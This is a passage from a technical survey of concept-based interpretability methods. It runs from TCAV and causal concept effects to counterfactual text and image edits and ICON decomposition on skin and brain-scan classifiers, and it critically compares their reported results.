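He and colleagues also report that their method is harder to manipulate. They tested it with an existing attack that alters the pictures of dots so that one layer of GoogLeNet responds to them more as it does to stripes. The score for dots and zebras in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with separate CAVs, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with the merged one. Averaged over all layers, the merged score still rose from 0.37 to 0.53, enough to change the apparent influence of dots from negative to positive.

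Some disagreement between layers may also be real. Kim and colleagues found that the signal for race in an image classifier grew stronger towards the last layers. A method that evens out the scores could hide such a pattern. Because dots seem irrelevant to zebras, He and colleagues treat a high score for dots as an error, but they did not test the merged scores on a network whose use of a concept is known. The networks that Kim and colleagues trained on captioned photographs could be used for that test, since their accuracy without captions gives a rough measure of what each one relies on.

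## Changing only the concept: coloured bars and edited restaurant reviews

The captioned photographs gave only a rough measure of what a network relies on. Editing the concept in the input, for instance by adding a ruler to a skin picture, tests this more directly. It shows the effect of the ruler itself, without relying on a vector that may not represent rulers, so researchers have also used such results to test concept vectors.

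### Setting a concept instead of observing it

Goyal and colleagues write the causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here, I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output for that image (usually the probability of a class), and E is an average over images. The do-operator in do(C = 1) means that someone sets the concept C to "present" in every image, whatever the image would otherwise have shown.

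Leaving out the do-operator gives a different quantity, E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0], which compares images that show the concept with images that don't. If cars and bicycles often appear together, the average bicycle probability is higher for photographs with cars, even if the classifier ignores cars. With the do-operator, every photograph appears once with a car and once without, so both averages cover the same bicycles and this difference disappears.

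Goyal and colleagues treat an image as the output of a process g:

I = g(C₀, C₁, ..., Cₖ, ε)

The C's are the concepts, and ε stands for everything else, such as the camera angle. An intervention fixes C₀, leaves the other inputs unchanged and runs g again. The effect therefore depends on g as well as on the classifier. For example, the same classifier may respond differently to cars in real traffic than to one cut-out of a car pasted into every photograph.

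### Red bars and green bars

For a program that draws simple shapes, g is known exactly. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, each image contains a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its colour, red or green. In the training data, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical bars were green. Even so, with enough training images, the network learned to make the same prediction for each bar and its recoloured copy, so the causal concept effect was zero.

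The calculation is easy to follow with invented numbers. This table gives the probability of "horizontal" that two networks assign to four bars, each drawn in both colours:

| Bar | Network A: red | Green | Difference | Network B: red | Green | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, on the left | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Horizontal, on the right | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
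| Vertical, on the left | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Vertical, on the right | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Average | | | 0 | | | 0.31 |

Both networks classify all eight images correctly, so their accuracy doesn't show that network B uses colour. Only the paired images clearly distinguish the two networks. Comparing red and green bars as they occur in the data hardly distinguishes them. With the 90 percent mix, network A's average probability of "horizontal" is 0.88 for red bars and 0.12 for green ones, a difference of 0.76. For network B, the difference is 0.84.

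The average effect can also be zero because individual effects cancel out, for instance if red raises the probability for bars on the left and lowers it for bars on the right. Checking the individual pairs as well as their average shows whether this has happened.

The TCAV score for colour in the real network was 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably distorted the score. If most of the red examples were horizontal, the vector for "red" would partly represent "horizontal", much as the vector for "red" partly represented triangles in the Elements images.

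Another possible explanation is that a TCAV score ignores the size of the change in the logit, whereas the causal effect here is a change in probability. If recolouring a bar lowers its logit from 8 to 7.5 in a two-class network, the probability falls only from 99.97 to 99.94 percent. A network that responded this way to every bar could have a TCAV score of 1.0 and a causal effect of almost zero, and both numbers would be correct. Comparing the logits of the recoloured pairs would show which explanation is right. Either way, it would be wrong to conclude from the score of 1.0 that colour matters to the network's decisions.

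### Generating the other picture

No program can redraw a photograph of a face with different hair and everything else unchanged. Goyal and colleagues therefore approximate g with a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the classifier's training images. Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, z, and its decoder turns z back into an image, given the class and the concept as separate inputs. After training, the decoder can produce two images from the same z and class, one with the concept and one without.

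They use the VAE in two ways. The decoder-only method draws random values of z, generates both images for each and compares the classifier's outputs. The encoder-decoder method starts from a real image, finds its z, generates a version with the concept reversed and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. The second method can explain the classifier's output for a particular image, such as one it got wrong.

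They tested both methods on the bars and on photographs of bathrooms and showers, into which they pasted the same object at the same size and position. They chose these two scenes because they are easy to confuse. With more distinct scenes, the classifier learned to ignore the object. A third test used CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, with a classifier for gender and blonde hair as the concept. The true effect there is unknown, so the reference comes from StarGAN, another image generator. The second column gives the share of each class that showed the concept in training:

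| Images | Share in each class | Reference effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | Difference without do | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bathrooms | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
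| Faces | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

For the bars and bathrooms, where the true effect is known, the decoder-only estimates were within about 0.06 of it. The encoder-decoder estimates were often far too low, perhaps because that method compares a real image with a generated one, and these differ in more than the concept. The encoder-decoder method looks better on the faces, but the StarGAN reference also subtracts the output for a generated image from the output for a real one, so the two methods may share some errors.

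The difference without the do-operator mostly reflects the dataset. For the first set of bars, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would give a difference of 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, and the reported value is 0.21.

A neutral TCAV score is 0.5, not 0, so it is fairer to compare the order of the scores than their values. For the three sets of bars in the table, the scores rise with the true effect. But the network trained on the 90 percent mix scored 1.0 with a true effect of zero, while a network with a true effect of 0.39 scored 0.96.

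The researchers also tested images of handwritten digits in which each digit had a typical colour. They measured the effect as the absolute change in probability, averaged over the ten classes. Its maximum is 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten probabilities by 1. As they loosened the link between digit and colour, the true effect fell from 0.094 to 0.058, and the decoder-only estimate fell from 0.097 to 0.061. The accuracy of the estimates also depended on the quality of the generator. Estimates from a convolutional VAE were 8 to 49 percent closer to the true effect than those from a simpler VAE.

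### How the generator can bring the correlation back

The VAE learns from the same images as the classifier, so it can learn the same accidental correlations. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a generator that adds cars when it is supposed to add only bicycles. Suppose that removing cars has no effect on the classifier's bicycle probability, but removing the road lowers it by 0.3. If the generator also removes the road in 40 percent of the pairs, the analyst will wrongly estimate that removing cars lowers the probability by 0.12 on average.

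They propose two tests to catch a bad generator. One treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. For the digits, that effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The other test adds a meaningless concept to half of the images at random. Its estimated effect was 0.003, close to the correct value of zero.

The researchers warn that passing these tests doesn't prove an estimate correct. The second test is especially lenient. A random label is unrelated to anything else in the images, so no correlation would lead the generator to change something else along with it. A harder test would use a concept that has no effect but is strongly correlated with one that does.

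### Restaurant reviews with one aspect edited

People can edit text more easily than photographs. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each while keeping the rest. The four aspects are food, service, ambiance and noise, and each can be positive, negative or, if the review doesn't reveal it, unknown. In a simplified example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. To make the service positive, the edited version describes a friendly waiter and keeps the praise for the lobster and decor.

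The editing expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect of each text, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the aspect matched the goal of the edit.

These pairs measure a model's behaviour directly. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict the star rating. Changing a review's comments on the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by an average of 1.84 stars and BERT's by 1.90. For noise, the increases were 0.72 and 0.75. The researchers describe the results as well aligned, but BERT's ratings rose considerably more than people's for service (1.42 stars against 0.98) and ambiance (1.27 against 0.93).

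The main purpose of the dataset, however, is to test explanation methods. The model outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect of an edit is a list of five changes. An explanation method has to predict this list from the original review. Suppose that the true changes are (0.1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5, −0.1), a vector of length 0.66. The researchers measure three kinds of error:

- Direction error is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors.
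- Size error is the difference between their lengths.
- Combined error is the distance between the two vectors.

A method that predicts half of each change has a direction error of 0, a size error of 0.33 and a combined error of 0.33. A method that predicts the right sizes but reverses all the signs has a direction error of 2, a size error of 0 and a combined error of 1.33.

### Simple baselines do best

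These are the average errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | How it predicts the effect | Direction | Size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Learner | Fits a simple model that predicts BERT's output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the aspect from BERT's activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similar review | Finds a real review with the aspects that the edited one should have | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
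| Difference without do | Compares average outputs for reviews with and without the aspect value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | Uses the concept sensitivity for each star rating | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | Trains a copy of BERT to forget the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Random | Subtracts two random sets of probabilities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides the prediction among a set of concept vectors | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |

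Finding a similar review was meant only as a baseline, yet it had the lowest size error and came close to the lowest direction error. The researchers conclude that most methods can't beat it. Across the four models they tested, TCAV and ConceptSHAP struggled to predict the direction of an effect better than chance.

The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage, though. Its sensitivity is a slope, and no scale converts that slope into the effect of a complete edit. If its values were all close to zero, its size and combined errors would be nearly equal, as they are here (0.78 and 0.82). TCAV also doesn't take the direction of the edit as input. If its estimate is much the same whether the food gets better or worse, and the test includes both kinds of edit, its direction errors will average about 1 even if its vector for food is good. INLP doesn't take the direction as input either, but it removes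 what a particular review reveals about the food, so its estimate differs between reviews that praise the food and reviews that complain about it.

The human edits aren't a perfect reference either. In 176 cases, the dataset has two edits of the same review with the same goal. Their majority star ratings mostly differ by at most one star, so even a perfect explanation method would show some error against a single edit.

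### Language models as editors

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), Gat, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human editors with ChatGPT. They told it to change one aspect and hold fixed any others that might distort the comparison. Averaged over the three kinds of error and five models, the error was 0.30 when the instructions included examples, compared with 0.58 for the similar-review baseline and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review. A small language model trained on the human edits did best, at 0.28. Averaging ten edits instead of using one lowered its error to 0.24.

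A language model may also make changes that nobody asked for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o almost always corrected typing errors, whatever its instructions. They were studying reward models, which score the answers of other language models during training. To measure the problem, they added typing errors only to film reviews that begin with a vowel. This created the kind of test that the digit experiment lacked, because beginning with a vowel was not expected to affect the score but was strongly correlated with typing errors.

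One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite therefore suggests that an opening vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero, because both have corrected spelling.

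Over the whole collection, this double rewriting kept the estimated effect near zero as the researchers added more typing errors, while the other estimates became less accurate. The decoder-only method for images has the same advantage, because it compares two generated images rather than a real one with a generated one. The double rewriting cost about 60 dollars for 25,000 reviews.

Double rewriting assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the concept's effect. If a language model lengthens reviews when making them more positive and shortens them when making them more negative, the changes in length won't cancel out.

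Another approach is to reject bad edits. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, keep an edited text only if the intended concept has changed and no more than one or two others have. Otherwise, the language model gets up to five more attempts, with feedback on what went wrong. But the same model writes and checks the edits, so it may miss their side effects. The check also covers only the listed concepts, which may not include typing errors.

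### A simulated world changes the ranking

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue that human edits are the wrong reference. People and language models both edit a text by changing as little as possible, so a test against human edits partly measures how well a language model imitates people. Toker and colleagues built three new datasets in which the effect of a change follows from explicit rules. The tasks are to diagnose a disease from a forum post, to assess a job applicant from a personal statement, and to predict from an interview whether a nurse will experience violence at work.

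Each dataset has a causal graph that specifies how concepts influence each other. In the job data, gender influences education and work experience. A program uses the graph and random noise to draw a value for each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text with those values. To change an applicant's gender, the program keeps the same noise, sets the new gender and recalculates the concepts that depend on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same template and background details about the writer.

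The ranking of the methods changed. The CEBaB column below comes from Gat and colleagues, and the errors in both columns are averages of the same three measures. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identified which of two changes affected an output probability more, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error on CEBaB | Error on LIBERTy | Correct order on LIBERTy |
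|---|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Match by predicted concepts | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by general similarity of the text | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by a network trained on the task | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.74 |

The matching methods all find a real text in the dataset that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original, but they measure resemblance differently. The most successful one on LIBERTy uses the activations of a network trained to predict the label.

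Toker and colleagues report that their comparison of matching methods agrees with the earlier one, but the results in the last row differ. On CEBaB, the corresponding method did no better than a random match. On LIBERTy, the method's error was only 0.16 for DeBERTa, a language model trained on the same task, but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where the next-best method had 0.52. The method probably works best when the matching network resembles the model it is meant to explain.

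Gat and colleagues had proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always put effects in the right order, provided the approximate texts produce, on average, the same predictions as true interventions would. On LIBERTy, edits by language models did no better than guessing, which is a warning that this guarantee may not hold in practice.

Concept vectors appear in this comparison only as part of ConceptSHAP, which ranks concepts for a whole dataset. In each of the two examples that Toker and colleagues show, ConceptSHAP found one of the three most important concepts. The best matching method found two in one example and all three in the other.

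### Two meanings of changing a concept

Recolouring a bar changes only its colour, but changing an applicant's gender in LIBERTy can also change their education and experience, because these can depend on gender in the causal graph. Statisticians call the combined result a total effect, whereas a direct effect is measured with education and experience held fixed.

In the job data, gender influences an applicant's quality only through other concepts. A model that uses education and experience correctly and does not use gender would therefore still show a total effect of gender. But an auditor looking for discrimination usually wants to know the effect of changing gender while the qualifications stay the same.

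It also affects how to read the finding by Toker and colleagues that GPT-4o is unusually insensitive to demographic concepts. They suggest that its developers trained it to be this way. Its sensitivity to gender in the job data was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the true effect in the simulation, but these totals don't show how much of the response came from gender itself. The pattern also has an exception, since GPT-4o was the most sensitive of the five models to race in the workplace-violence data, at 0.72 compared with a true effect of 0.48.

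Anyone editing images faces the same choice. An analyst who adds rain to a street scene must decide whether the road should also become wet. Recent work edits images with diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise. For example, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) changes attributes such as a fringe of hair and records the change in a classifier's score. Adding the edited faces to the training data raised an age classifier's accuracy on people with a fringe from 68 to 96 percent, which suggests that the edits captured something the classifier had handled badly.

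*Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) takes the consequences of an edit into account. A vision-language model first lists every other concept the edit would change, such as a wet road when rain is added, and the diffusion model then changes them all together. The picture is more believable, but if the classifier's output changes, the analyst can't tell whether the rain or the wet road was responsible. The result also depends on which effects the vision-language model predicts.

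*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a user switch concepts on and off while the generator accounts for correlations between features. The classifier is built into the generator, so the method explains that classifier rather than one that already exists. It also looks for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, rather than measuring how much a concept matters on average.

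Some concepts can only be removed by replacing them. A bar that isn't red has to be another colour, so the effect of red is always relative to a replacement. For concepts with several values, Goyal and colleagues average over the alternatives. This gives a single number, but it can hide differences between the alternatives. For example, replacing red with blue might have an effect while replacing it with orange has none.

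### Inputs the model might never meet

An edit can produce an input unlike those the model normally receives. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) points out that changing one concept without changing the concepts correlated with it can make a text inconsistent, so it uses real examples that differ in several features at once.

A test for a suspected shortcut, however, needs unusual combinations. In the bars with a 99 percent mix, a green horizontal bar is rare, so a network that relies on colour will seldom make mistakes while the mix stays the same. The measured effect of 0.58 indicates what could happen if the mix changed, not how often the network will fail in everyday use. The mix would change, for example, if a model that had learned to read a hospital's tag were moved to a hospital without tags.

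Traces of the editing are a more serious problem. If pasting a ruler into a skin picture leaves a sharp outline, the classifier may respond to the outline. An analyst can check for this by making an edit that leaves the concept unchanged, such as replacing one ruler with another in the same place. If the prediction changes, some of the apparent effect of rulers may come from the editing.

Matching avoids such traces because both inputs are real, but the two then differ in many ways besides the concept. Suitable matches may also not exist. In one version of the Elements images, red and triangles always occur together, so there is no red square to match with a red triangle. A generator trained on the same data would have no examples of red squares either, so its picture of one might be wrong. An analyst would have to draw one, and the network's response to it would still not show which of the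 two properties the network relies on for the pictures it normally receives.

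## Skin and brain images: testing many correlated concepts together

An auditor can draw a red square or paste a ruler into a skin picture, but can't edit a brain scan to reflect a change in the person's income alone. For concepts like income, the auditor has to use existing scans, and most concepts in medical data are correlated. For example, older people are more often retired and tend to have higher blood pressure and slower reactions. A CAV for any one of these concepts will partly represent the others.

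*ICON decomposition*, which Rane, Simnacher and colleagues published in August 2026, proposes analysing all the concepts at once. Their method, ICON ("Independent Canonical concepts"), divides the variance of a layer's activations among a list of concepts and reports how much none of them explains.

### Dividing up a layer

The analyst needs a probe dataset in which every picture has a label for each concept and for the outcome the network should predict, such as the diagnosis. The analyst treats the outcome as another concept, which stands in for any unlisted legitimate features. The analyst records the layer's activations for each picture, then rescales every activation and every concept to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

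The next step is partial least squares, a standard statistical method for relating two large tables. Here, one table, H, contains the activations and the other, C, contains the concepts and the outcome. The method looks for a weighted mix of the activations and a weighted mix of the concepts that vary together as much as possible. Formally, it finds weight vectors u and v, each of length 1, that maximise

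Cov(Hu, Cv)

The concept mix might consist mostly of sex, with a little body mass index. The method then subtracts this pair of mixes from the two tables and searches what remains for another pair. Each new activation mix, or component, is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The search stops when another pair would add less than 1 percent to the squared covariance explained.

Each component accounts for a known part of the layer's variance, and the last step assigns that part to individual concepts with a sequential sum of squares. The analyst ranks the concepts by the size of their weights in v, predicts the component from the top-ranked concept alone, then adds the others one at a time in order. Each concept is credited with the improvement in the prediction that it brings. A concept's importance is its total credit over all components. In every layer, the importances and the unexplained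 share of the variance add up to 1.

A layer with a single activation shows how this works. Suppose that some skin pictures show the rim of a microscope lens and some show a timestamp, and that the two have a correlation of 0.5. After rescaling, the activation in network A is 0.8 × lens plus noise, so this network ignores timestamps. In network B, it is 0.6 × lens + 0.4 × timestamp plus noise. Grömping, in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), gives formulas for two correlated variables that lead to these shares of the variance:

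| Rule | A: lens | A: timestamp | B: lens | B: timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Each concept added last | 0.48 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Average of both orders | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| ICON | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

In network B, the lens has a correlation of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 with the activation, so it explains 0.64 of the variance alone. The two concepts together explain 0.76, so the timestamp adds 0.12, and 0.24 remains unexplained. Testing each concept alone counts the overlap twice, so the results for network B add up to 1.13 instead of 0.76. ICON assigns the whole overlap to the lens. That is right for network A, where the timestamp should get nothing, but less convincing for network B.

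### A simulation with 85 irrelevant concepts

The researchers checked ICON against known answers using ToyBrains, a program that draws small pictures of coloured shapes. They defined 100 concepts, of which 15 influence the picture. Two of those 15 also influence the outcome, so a network can use them as shortcuts. Of the other 85 concepts, 60 are merely correlated with one of the 15 (the researchers call these "spuriously correlated"), 3 influence only the outcome, and 22 are unrelated to anything else.

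The researchers trained 90 networks, one for each combination of six sets of rules, five network sizes and three random starts. Every explanation method received the same 500 pictures and 30 of the concepts. They defined a concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing the concept in the program. This measure resembles the causal concept effect but uses activations instead of a class probability. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares, so an error of 0.34 means a method assigned 34 percent of the importance to the wrong concepts.

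| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 (each concept added last) |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 (each concept added last) |

ICON did better in the inner layers mainly because it assigned lower scores to irrelevant concepts. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's score grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with a linear probe, but by at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON's error in the layer before the logit also stayed near 0.20 when the researchers supplied all 100 concepts, while the errors of the other methods rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

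The comparison favours ICON in two ways. First, the true importance is a share of variance, which is what ICON estimates. The researchers acknowledge that a probe's accuracy and a TCAV score are different quantities, so they would show some error even if measured perfectly. Second, the researchers drew the 15 relevant concepts independently of one another, so the simulation never includes two correlated concepts that both influence the picture. That situation occurs in network B and is where ICON's rule is most doubtful.

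Partial R² slightly beat ICON on the logit, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Partial R² is an ordinary regression measure of how much worse the prediction of the logit becomes when one concept is left out. An auditor who cares only about the network's output may not need a new method, at least with a list of about 30 concepts.

### Microscopes and timestamps in skin pictures

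The next test used the ISIC 2019 skin pictures. The researchers inserted a microscope lens into 0 to 90 percent of the melanoma pictures, in steps of 10, and trained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on each version. They measured how much each network relied on the lens by taking the difference between its accuracy on test pictures with lenses inserted at the same rate as in training and its accuracy on pictures without lenses. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with lenses in 10 percent of the melanoma pictures to 7.0 for the one trained with lenses in 90 percent.

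They then audited all ten networks on the same pictures, with a lens in one in ten melanoma pictures. The list had nine diagnoses and nine artifacts, which are features that come from how a picture was taken, such as rulers and sticking plasters. At the logits, the lens's importance rose from about 0 to 43 percent as the networks' reliance on it grew. These percentages exclude unexplained variance so that the researchers could compare ICON with methods that don't report it.

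ICON also showed at which layers the networks differed. The early layers encoded the lens even in the network trained on images without one, because the lens was visible in the test images. That network filtered it out in the later layers, but in a network trained with lenses in 40 percent of melanoma images, it remained prominent up to the logits.

Two further tests looked for false alarms:

- The researchers audited the network trained without lenses on pictures where lenses and melanoma were increasingly correlated, from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1 percent in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12 percent.
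- They added a timestamp, which no network had seen in training, to pictures with a lens and audited the network trained with 40 percent. ICON again stayed below 1 percent. A CAV computed as a difference of means gave the timestamp about 9 percent, and one from a linear classifier swung between 0.5 and 11 percent from one version of the test pictures to the next.

Some of that swing may come from testing at the logits, where a single CAV's TCAV score is always 0 or 1.

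The researchers treat zero as the correct score in both tests, because a network can't have learned to rely on something absent from its training data. But the network can still respond to it. If it responds to a timestamp's thin strokes as it does to hairs, adding a timestamp may change the melanoma logit, and a positive score would then be correct. Since the researchers inserted the timestamps themselves, they could have compared the logits for each picture with and without one.

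*DDxBasis* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers planted a small dot in skin pictures and measured how much it raised the melanoma logit relative to the average of the other classes. The classifier's logits are an exact sum of separate parts, so the researchers could also identify which part was responsible. They then had a vision-language model name that part from example pictures. It ranked "a green dot" first in all three runs, ahead of every clinical term and five wrong colours.

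An analyst who inserts an artifact can also avoid the correlation instead of correcting for it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes training pictures in which random noise or a small square is associated with one class, and test pictures in which it is equally common in both classes. On the test pictures, a probe can't score well at detecting the square just by recognising the diagnosis. ICON is more useful for concepts that nobody can insert, so its results on brain scans matter more.

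### Binge drinking in brain scans

Both brain models use scans from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older people. The 30 concepts cover demographics, income and work, physical and mental health, cognitive tests and scanner settings.

The first model classifies people as either binge drinking at least weekly or never binge drinking. The ICON researchers wanted to know whether brain structure predicts alcohol misuse in older people, as *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (Rane, de Man and colleagues, 2022) had found in adolescents. The model was right 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

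ICON's importance score for sex rose steadily through the network to about 40 percent at the logit, the highest of any concept. The outcome added almost nothing once sex was taken into account. A network with a different design gave a similar result, with 46 percent for sex. The linear probe gave high scores to sex, the outcome and several health concepts, so it was unclear whether the model had learned anything besides sex.

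A calculation supports ICON's result. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in these data. With groups of roughly equal size, guessing binge drinking from sex alone would be correct about 61.5 percent of the time, slightly more often than the model.

The researchers checked the result by training a new model on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3 percent, so about two thirds of the advantage over guessing disappeared. With about 1,200 test participants, the remaining 3.3 points are a little over two standard errors, which is weak evidence of a further signal. The new model's poor accuracy shows that the scans contained little besides sex that could be used to predict drinking. Because the new model is a different network, this is only indirect evidence that the first model relied on sex. Measuring the first model's accuracy separately for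 men and women would have tested that reliance directly.

Other research makes a weak signal plausible. In *Exploratory brain-wide analyses predicting binge drinking*, Visontay, Byrne and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from brain scans at age 9 to 10 which children would avoid binge drinking until 16 or 17, but the predictions were poor.

### Brain age

The second model predicts a person's age from a scan, with an average error of 2.89 years. Researchers hope that the brain-age gap, the difference between predicted and actual age, can reveal accelerated ageing caused by disease. The gap would be less useful if the predictions depended on scanner settings or social circumstances.

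At the output, ICON attributed 77 percent of the variance to age and less than 1 percent to the other concepts together. The linear probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and several other concepts. To decide between the two methods, the researchers took the top five concepts from each, excluding age. This produced a set of eight concepts, of which employment, sex and income appeared only on the probe's list.

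One check used two groups of participants selected to have the same spread of ages. A concept such as blood pressure kept its usual correlation with age in one group and had almost none in the other. If the model used blood pressure as a stand-in for age, its predictions should be worse in the second group.

The other check is a conditional independence test. One flexible regression predicts the model's output from age and the other seven concepts, and another predicts the concept being tested from the same information. If the errors of the two regressions are correlated, the output depends on the concept in a way that age and the other concepts don't explain. With eight tests, a P value counts as significant only if it is below 0.00625.

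| Concept | ICON importance | Probe score | Change in error (years) | P value, conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of scan | 0.004 | 0.001 | not testable | < 0.001 |
| Reaction time | 0.001 | 0.082 | +0.010 | < 0.001 |
| Frequency of alcohol use | 0.001 | 0.007 | −0.031 | < 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.069 | 0.48 |
| Blood pressure | 0.001 | 0.072 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
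| Household income | 0.000 | 0.072 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Sex | 0.000 | 0.108 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Employment status | 0.000 | 0.360 | not testable | 0.15 |

None of the changes in error was significant, and the largest was about 25 days. The conditional test found a dependence on exactly the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. Neither check supported the three concepts that only the probe had ranked highly.

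The agreement is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The first check could not be run for the top concept on each list (scan date and employment status) because some combinations with age were missing. For instance, nobody in the youngest group was retired. Blood pressure narrowly missed significance in the second check. Like ICON, but unlike the probe, that check takes age into account. The probe's high score for employment means that predicted age is a good clue to whether someone has retired, which is not evidence of a shortcut.

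The conditional test can also miss some dependencies. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) explains that the test detects a dependency only if the two sets of errors are correlated on average. If a later scan date raised the predicted age of women and lowered that of men by the same amount, the two effects would cancel out.

The small effect of the scan date is believable. *Mapping brain endophenotypes associated with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis genetic risk* describes slow drifts in UK Biobank's imaging data, and *Multimodal MRI marker of cognition* corrects scans for the date, the site and the position of the scanner table.

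The 77 percent for age largely reflects the model's accuracy. When a network outputs a single number and one concept dominates, that concept's importance is close to its squared correlation with the output. Most of the other 23 percent is the brain-age gap, after correcting for its average relationship with age. For someone using the gap as a sign of disease, the scan date's share is therefore about 1.7 percent (0.4 out of 23) rather than 0.4 percent, though it is still small.

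### A large share of a layer can matter little

The share of a layer's variance that a feature explains is a poor guide to whether the network uses that feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to output two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, and the hard one about 5 percent. ICON's rescaling of each activation would probably not remove this imbalance, because most individual activations also responded to the easy feature.

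The ToyBrains data show the same gap between the concepts present in a layer and those the network uses. Two layers before the logit, the 13 concepts that influence only the picture accounted for 72 to 84 percent of the true importance, compared with 1 or 2 percent at the logit. Even a perfectly accurate estimate for the earlier layer could therefore describe mostly information that the network discards before the logit.

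The researchers address this by following each concept through the layers to see whether it persists to the output. This worked well for the microscope lens. But the evidence that the network uses a concept then comes mostly from the last layer, where ICON had no advantage in the simulation. In the inner layers, ICON has the same basic limitation as a probe, because it never runs the layers that follow.

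Even at the logit, a concept's share of the variance depends on how common the concept is, as well as on the size of its effect. Suppose a mark raises the melanoma logit by 5 in every picture that shows it, and the logit otherwise has a variance of 4. If half of the pictures show the mark, it accounts for 61 percent of the variance. If 1 percent show it, it accounts for 6 percent, although its effect on each of those pictures is the same. A rare mark could therefore seem unimportant in an audit and still change the diagnosis for every patient who has it. The share also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the mark makes a melanoma diagnosis more or less likely.

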